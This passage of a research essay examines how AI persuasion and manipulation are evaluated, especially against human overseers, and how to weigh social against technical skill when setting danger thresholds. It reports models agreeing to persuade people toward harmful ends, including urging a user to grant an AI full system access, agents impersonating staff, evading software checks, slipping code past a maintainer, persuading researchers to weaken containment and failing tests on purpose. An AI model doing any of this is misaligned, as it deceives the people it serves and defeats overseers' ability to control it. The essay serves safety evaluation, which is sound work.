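The count of tactics is uncertain because another language model did the counting. That model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

The main results are probably better evidence about persuasion than about manipulation, since someone might change sides after hearing a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

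In DeepMind's summary of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the AI instructed to manipulate got 55% of its opponents to switch on health and only 49% on policy. The AI did worst relative to the cards on health largely because the health cards worked so well. They were reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. Participants also found the AI less helpful and more repetitive on health, possibly because of its built-in caution about medical topics.

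Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model on British volunteers about public policy therefore learns fairly little about how the model would affect Indian investors, and probably less about how it would affect someone whose job is to approve payments. None of the participants had a duty to refuse anything. The study also didn't test personal side information, and it lists highly personalized manipulation as future work. According to King, DeepMind's next experiments will cover audio, video, images and AI agents.

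### A null result with few people

Google used a smaller version of this experiment when deciding whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures, but did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model was below the manipulation threshold and not near the level that would trigger an early warning.

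FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, disputes how reassuring this is. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, note that the estimated odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled from the old model to the new one; the study was just too small to rule out chance.

If each model talked to 100 people who disagreed with it, and the older one changed 35 minds while the newer one changed 45, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −3.5 to 23.5 percentage points. This result would be compatible with both no improvement and a very large one. Kowal and colleagues are right that the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive. The later study of 10,101 people doesn't settle the question either, because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

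### Will a model try?

FAR.AI's own test measures models' willingness to persuade. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to incitement to serious crimes. A second model played the listener, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Because no human heard the arguments, the researchers could include topics that would be unethical to test on people. They also argue that success is the wrong measure for the worst topics, because persuading even a tiny share of listeners could do serious harm.

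In August 2025, many leading models tried to persuade a listener of clearly harmful things when asked, and even the cautious Claude Opus 4 did so about 30% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had started working on the problem after the first test.

The test category most directly relevant to safeguards covers attempts to get around rules or human control, such as convincing a user to give the AI full access to a computer system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved much less in this category. They refused only 15–20% of these requests and similar requests about conspiracy theories, up from roughly none.

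Willingness can also vary greatly with a model's settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% of the time when set to reason at length. The two other companies' models stayed near zero at both settings. The researchers also showed with GPT-4o that retraining can remove refusals altogether, so a low score is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a model they can retrain.

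The test also gives little evidence about what a model does when nobody asks it to persuade anyone. Nobody told Mythos 5 to pressure an open-source maintainer, for example. DeepMind came a bit closer to measuring this by having Gemini 3 Pro simply help a simulated user make a decision, and found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its responses. But simulated users can give misleading results. When the AI had a side to argue for, it used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated users as with real people.

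### Models as targets

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has tested persuasion on both humans and AI models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from several companies in seven areas of risk. It placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, a rating that calls for stronger protections and controlled release. None reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks.

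The institute set each boundary separately, and significantly shifting someone's opinion is probably much easier than carrying out a cyberattack without help. The results therefore don't show that the models were better at manipulating people than at hacking.

The 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests whether ten newer models can reverse another model's attitude or manipulate its vote. It also proposes a training method that teaches models to resist being talked out of a sound position, which could be useful when the overseer is itself an AI. But results against a model poorly predict results against a person. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 had very different success rates with bots and humans.

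### Where the people are missing

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's hacking skill by having it break into simulated systems to find a hidden piece of data. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that tested single steps, such as exploiting a known flaw. It solved none of the 13 newer challenges that simulated a whole attack. It could run commands, write programs and search the web, but Google doesn't mention any employees it could deceive or human defenders watching for it.

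Google's analysis of past cyberattacks suggests why testing skill with people matters. Before choosing what to test, its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven stages. One stage is delivery, which means getting malicious code to the target. Attackers often do this by persuading someone to open it.

Other developers' tests look similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists hidden-data challenges, simulated networks and simulated attacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses cybersecurity and manipulation in separate chapters, as xAI does. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyber and CBRN risks but none for manipulation.

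There are partial exceptions. In one of Google's stealth tests, a model works as a customer-support agent that can resolve more requests by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. This resembles getting past a human overseer, but the overseer is software. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of the four stealth tests. Shanghai AI Lab simulated groups of AI agents using social engineering and impersonation to commit fraud, but it reported the results under collusion and did not assign them a risk zone. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that one test involved real staff in November 2026, when agents running on Gemini 4 Argon sent messages to a research institute, with some of the agents posing as its employees.

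Even when a developer tests both hacking and manipulation, the scores aren't comparable. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Its manipulation test measures the average effect across everyone who talked to the model. A message that worked on only 2% of people would hardly change that average, but an attacker who sent it to hundreds of people would probably succeed at least once, which would be enough to pass under Google's rule for hacking.

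A single attack can also span several categories. Google treats hacking and manipulation as two kinds of misuse, and getting around human oversight as a form of misalignment. The agent that tried to slip malicious code past a maintainer was doing all three. A model could stay below all three thresholds and still be skilled enough to succeed in an attack that combines them.

### Is persuasion a catastrophic risk?

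The case for treating persuasion less urgently is mostly about large audiences. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, argues that AI can produce propaganda cheaply but can't supply the trusted audience and access to platforms that political influence requires. Velez and colleagues' field experiment supports this, since eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved anyone. Google expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it advises against very costly security for models that reach its manipulation level. (It recommends the same minimum security for its cyber level, so this is less of a downgrade than it sounds.)

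A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model crosses it, and the best available experiment measures opinions about invented supplements. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is therefore reasonable, but dropping a category also removes a reason to develop better measurements.

These arguments are much weaker when the target is an overseer. An attacker who needs only one approval doesn't need an audience or a platform, and the overseer is already paying attention. The harm can also happen too quickly for social defences such as public debate and news coverage to prevent it. A payment can leave the bank within minutes of someone approving it, and malicious code can reach thousands of computers before anyone notices.

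Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, study risks such as an AI persuading researchers inside an AI company to make decisions that weaken the AI's containment or oversight. They developed five scenarios and asked selected researchers which were the most dangerous. The answers varied widely, mainly because the researchers disagreed about how well AI persuasion would work in each scenario. Experiments with overseers could help settle this, but the company tests described here have so far measured persuasion mostly on volunteers who had nothing to protect.

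## How should an evaluation weigh skill with people against technical skill?

The value of each skill depends on how the safeguard works, so no fixed weight can be right. A simple model of an attack with one technical step and one human step shows how much the right weight can vary.

### The same skill against two safeguards

Let t be the chance that the technical step succeeds and h the chance that the human step succeeds, and assume for now that the two are independent. This illustration does not model any real system.

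In some systems, either step is enough. An attacker might break into a server or persuade an employee to hand over the same files, and fails only if both attempts fail. The chance of success is

1 − (1 − t)(1 − h).

In other cases, the attacker needs both kinds of skill. For example, a maintainer has to accept the malicious code, and the code has to get past automated security checks. The chance of success is then t × h.

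Suppose t is 10%, and a new model raises h from 10% to 30%. If either step is enough, the overall chance of success rises from 19% to 37%. If the attacker needs both, it rises from 1% to 3%. The same improvement adds 18 percentage points in one case and two in the other. (The smaller gain still triples the number of successful attacks, which matters if the attacker can try thousands of targets.)

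The weight on skill with people should be the derivative of each formula with respect to h, which is 1 − t when either step is enough and t when the attacker needs both. If t is 10%, each extra percentage point of h adds 0.9 points of overall success in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The weights on technical skill are 1 − h and h, respectively.

An evaluation should give more weight to the stronger skill if either step is enough to defeat the safeguard, and to the weaker skill if the attacker needs both. For example, if a model succeeds at the human step 30% of the time and at the technical step 10% of the time, each percentage point gained on the technical step helps three times as much as one gained on the human step against a system that requires both.

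*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two formulas and adds a third case, in which several methods would work but the attacker can try only one, as might happen if a failed phone call would alert the security team. If the attacker picks the better method, the chance of success is the larger of t and h, so only the stronger skill counts.

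### When the steps affect each other

In practice the two steps are rarely independent. A company that trains its staff badly may also be slow to update its software. Suppose that half of all companies are careful, with t at 2% and h at 10%, and half are careless, with t at 18% and h at 50%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, but the chance of getting past both steps is 4.6%, not 3%. The chance of getting past at least one falls from 37% to 35.4%. Assuming independence causes an error of 1.6 points in both cases, which is serious for the first estimate and trivial for the second.

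Success at one step can also change the chance of success at the next. Murray and colleagues account for this by estimating each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded. When the attacker needs both steps, the weight on h is the chance that the technical step works after someone has been deceived. In the Twitter hack that chance was close to 100%. At Cloudflare's login page, which also required a security key, it was close to zero. An evaluation should therefore measure technical skill from the position an attacker would be in after a successful deception, where the technical step may be much easier than from outside.

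Skills can also improve together. If a new model doubles both t and h from 10% to 20%, its chance of getting past both steps rises from 1% to 4%. Someone who looked at each improvement separately would expect either one to raise that chance to only 2%.

### A test that could measure substitution

Researchers could test whether knowledge of a person can replace technical skill by varying the two separately in one experiment. They would give a randomly chosen half of the attackers information about their targets. They would also give a separately randomized half technical help, such as a working tool for the technical step. This would produce four groups. An attack would count as successful only if it defeated the whole safeguard. The attackers could be AI models or people using them.

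Statisticians call this a factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the 1930s, when Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates were using such designs in agriculture. Fisher argued that testing each ingredient in a separate experiment reveals nothing about how they interact. To learn that, researchers have to test the first ingredient both with and without the second.

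The interaction is the effect of side information on attackers who have technical help, minus its effect on attackers who don't. (Yates halved this figure to make it as precise as the other estimates.) The table shows what the simple model predicts if t and h both start at 10% and each kind of help raises its own step to 30%.

| Safeguard | Neither | Side information only | Technical help only | Both | Interaction |
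|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either step is enough | 19% | 37% | 37% | 51% | −4 points |
| Attacker needs both steps | 1% | 3% | 3% | 9% | +4 points |

A negative interaction means each kind of help is less useful to an attacker who already has the other, as we would expect if one can substitute for the other. A positive interaction means each makes the other more useful. Comparing only the two middle groups can't distinguish these cases, because in both rows attackers with only side information do exactly as well as attackers with only technical help, although in the second row hardly any attackers in either group get in.

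Researchers would have to choose in advance whether to measure effects as ratios or in percentage points. In the second row, side information triples the success rate with or without technical help, so an analysis based on ratios would find no interaction. *Asymmetric Independence Model for Detecting Interactions between Variables* (2015) illustrates the same problem with two statistical models that make different assumptions about what "no interaction" looks like. Percentage points seem more suitable here because they reflect the number of additional successful attacks.

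A more ambitious version would test several levels of technical help and find the level at which attackers without side information do as well as those with it. That would show how much technical help the side information can replace, as in the example of the four-digit code.

### How large would it have to be?

Interactions are hard to measure. If either step is enough, detecting the four-point interaction in the table would take about 17,000 attempts on different targets, assuming an 80% chance of detection and the usual threshold of P < 0.05. ISIS-2, a heart-attack trial that Walwyn and colleagues describe, had about that many patients (17,187). Detecting the average effect of side information would take fewer than 300 attempts.

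The interaction needs 64 times as many attempts because it is a quarter as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as big. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an interaction half as large as the main effect, which needs 16 times the sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests planning for about four times the sample, which is enough only if the interaction is as large as the main effect. The same guidelines recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would increase the 17,000 attempts to about 29,000.

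The experiment would need far fewer attempts if the help were stronger. If a tested tool raised t from 10% to 90% and side information raised h from 10% to 50%, about 160 attempts would be enough, or 280 at the stricter threshold. But side information may help much less. If it raised h only from 10% to 14%, a gain like the one in the German phishing test, the experiment would need about 15,000 attempts even if the tool still raised t to 90%.

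Existing studies are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists tests of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, each with 8 to 153 participants.

Moore and colleagues' persuasion game shows the risk of using a small sample. It varied side information and the type of persuader (o3 or a human), but not technical help. The researchers planned 200 games per condition with human targets, but halved that number because so many participants dropped out that the full sample would have been too expensive. After exclusions, they had 184 games in one experiment and 146 in the other. The interaction between side information and type of persuader was very clear when the target was a bot. With human targets, it was absent in the first experiment and barely significant in the second (P = 0.043).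 The second result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, or under looser rules for excluding games.

### Consent and realism

Participants have to consent, but an overseer who is expecting an attack will probably be more careful than usual. Moore and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and told participants only afterwards whether they had been talking to an AI. Researchers studying overseers could ask staff to agree months ahead to a test at an unannounced time. They could use only side information that staff chose to provide, record staff decisions but no passwords, and keep individual results from employers. The guidelines for AI trials also call for naming possible harms in advance and reporting any that occur.

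The attackers would need to be cut off from the internet, so that they couldn't target outsiders as the agents in AISI's test did.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethics review, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and a developer may have a newer model by then.

It would be easier to pay people to act as overseers. They could review a mixture of good and bad submissions and earn a bonus for each correct decision, which would give them a reason both to approve and to refuse. They still wouldn't have a job or reputation at stake, but they would resemble real overseers much more than volunteers discussing a policy would.

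Using language models to play the staff would be cheaper still, but they have a flaw that is especially damaging in this kind of experiment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model uses the rest of the conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out. Suppose a researcher tells it to play a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language about exercise, the model may start to play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. The two conversations then differ in both the coach and the man, so the researcher can't tell which one caused a difference in the results.

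The same thing could happen with a simulated accountant, who could be a different person in each of the experiment's four groups. An email that mentions a coworker and a shared project might lead the model to play someone in a small, trusting office, while a generic email might lead it to play someone at a large bank. The first email would then appear to have made the accountant less careful, when it had changed who the accountant was.

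Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking the simulated person about something the experiment couldn't have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between groups, the groups contain different simulated people. Specifying more about the person in advance can reduce the problem, but it does so reliably only when the details are relevant to the experiment. Less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

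Even if the simulated people stay the same, they may not behave like real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies with mixed results. In one, people's skill at leading teams of AI agents correlated strongly (0.81) with their skill at leading human teams. Another concluded that language models cannot yet replace people in psychometric research. Simulated staff are probably good enough for finding faults in an experiment before it starts, but the estimates should come from experiments with real people.

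### Can poor theory of mind make a model safe?

A developer might hope to avoid such experiments by showing that its model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) explain how this could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that using a particular AI system is acceptably safe. They call this an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model couldn't succeed even if it tried.

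A direct inability argument relies on the model failing at realistic attempts to manipulate people. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting that standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task even if the model never succeeded, and they say that realistic tests need human participants.

An indirect argument takes much less work. The argument is that the model lacks at least one of the abilities it would need, such as awareness of its own situation, strategic planning or theory of mind, which Dassanayake and colleagues call "essential" for manipulation. Researchers can test for these abilities without human targets.

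Moore and colleagues' results are a serious problem for the claim about theory of mind. Dassanayake and colleagues want tests in which a model has to draw out missing information over several turns, and the hidden version of the persuasion game is almost exactly such a test. In that version, o3 failed against the bot, which a developer could have cited as evidence of inability, but it persuaded about half of its human targets.

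Whether o3's weakness would still matter against a suspicious overseer is untested, so a safety case shouldn't depend on it. If manipulation requires only a looser kind of theory of mind, such as knowing what people usually find convincing, then leading models clearly have it already, and the argument couldn't show that any of them were safe.

Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that indirect arguments are weaker than direct ones, because they hold only if the list of necessary abilities covers every way a model could succeed. Models can also fail on purpose if they realise that someone is testing them. A low score for theory of mind is therefore little reassurance, though a high score is still a reason to investigate further.

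### Estimating each step of an attack

An evaluation can also start with a particular attack, estimate how much AI helps at each step, and derive the weights from those estimates. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it causes. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each necessary step.

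They also divide an increase in risk between its causes. When the attacker needs every step, each step's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it improves. If AI triples h and doubles t, success becomes six times as likely, and skill with people accounts for log 3 ÷ log 6, or about 61%, of the increase.

This is a sensible way to derive weights, but the weights for the human steps rest on very little data. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they based their estimates for those steps on how well models did at hacking tasks. Nine human experts estimated AI's effects in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Language models playing experts estimated the effects in that scenario and the other eight. In the ransomware scenario, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk than the models did, in some cases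 more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It identifies the bottleneck, the stage that is hardest or most expensive for the attacker, and then tests how far AI reduces the cost of that stage. If an attack takes 10 hours of social engineering and 90 hours of technical work, an AI that did all the social engineering would save 10% of the time, while one that halved the technical work would save 45%. In romance-baiting, where most of the labour goes into winning trust, social engineering would count for more than technical work. The framework includes phishing, but the 50 challenges used to test models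 are hacking exercises and simulated environments.

Murray and colleagues say the ideal would be to measure outcomes directly, by comparing how often attacks succeed with and without AI. But this is expensive, impractical for something like state espionage, and informative only about AI models that already exist. Direct measurement could be combined with expert estimates. Experiments with overseers would measure the chance of success at the human step, where expert guesses are weakest, and the rest of the risk model could still rely on estimates.

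### Should technical thresholds be lower for persuasive models?

Developers generally set a danger threshold for hacking ability without considering how good the AI is with people. This could be a mistake. Suppose, in the simple model, that an attacker needs both steps and a developer wants to keep the overall chance of success below 3%. If h is 10%, t must stay below 30%. If h rises to 30%, t must stay below 10%, so the old threshold is three times too high. Dassanayake and colleagues argue similarly that in manipulation, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and that thresholds should allow for this.

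Lowering the hacking threshold is much less useful when either step is enough. Suppose the developer's limit is 20%. With h at 10%, t can be up to about 11%. With h at 30%, the model is over the limit even if it has no technical skill. A stricter hacking threshold can't fix that, so the developer or the organisation at risk has to protect the person, for instance by requiring a second, independent approval.

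Developers also have good reasons not to lower thresholds automatically for persuasive models. A developer that lowered its hacking threshold based on today's opinion experiments could delay a useful model, including one that would help defenders, because it was good at changing people's opinions about food supplements. And if all the leading models are persuasive, adjusting the threshold for each one would amount to lowering it for all of them, and it would be simpler to adopt the lower threshold openly.

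It also matters who is attacking. A criminal using AI can supply the social skill, so a threshold for misuse should assume a competent human deceiver, however awkward the model is. The model's own social skill would then mainly affect how many people the criminal can approach. An AI system acting without human help has only its own skills, so the argument for adjusting the threshold is stronger in that case.

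For now, a high persuasion score would be more useful for triggering a combined test than for changing the threshold by a fixed amount. In this test, the model would have to get past both a technical barrier and a person paid to refuse bad requests, and the developer would count how often it succeeded.
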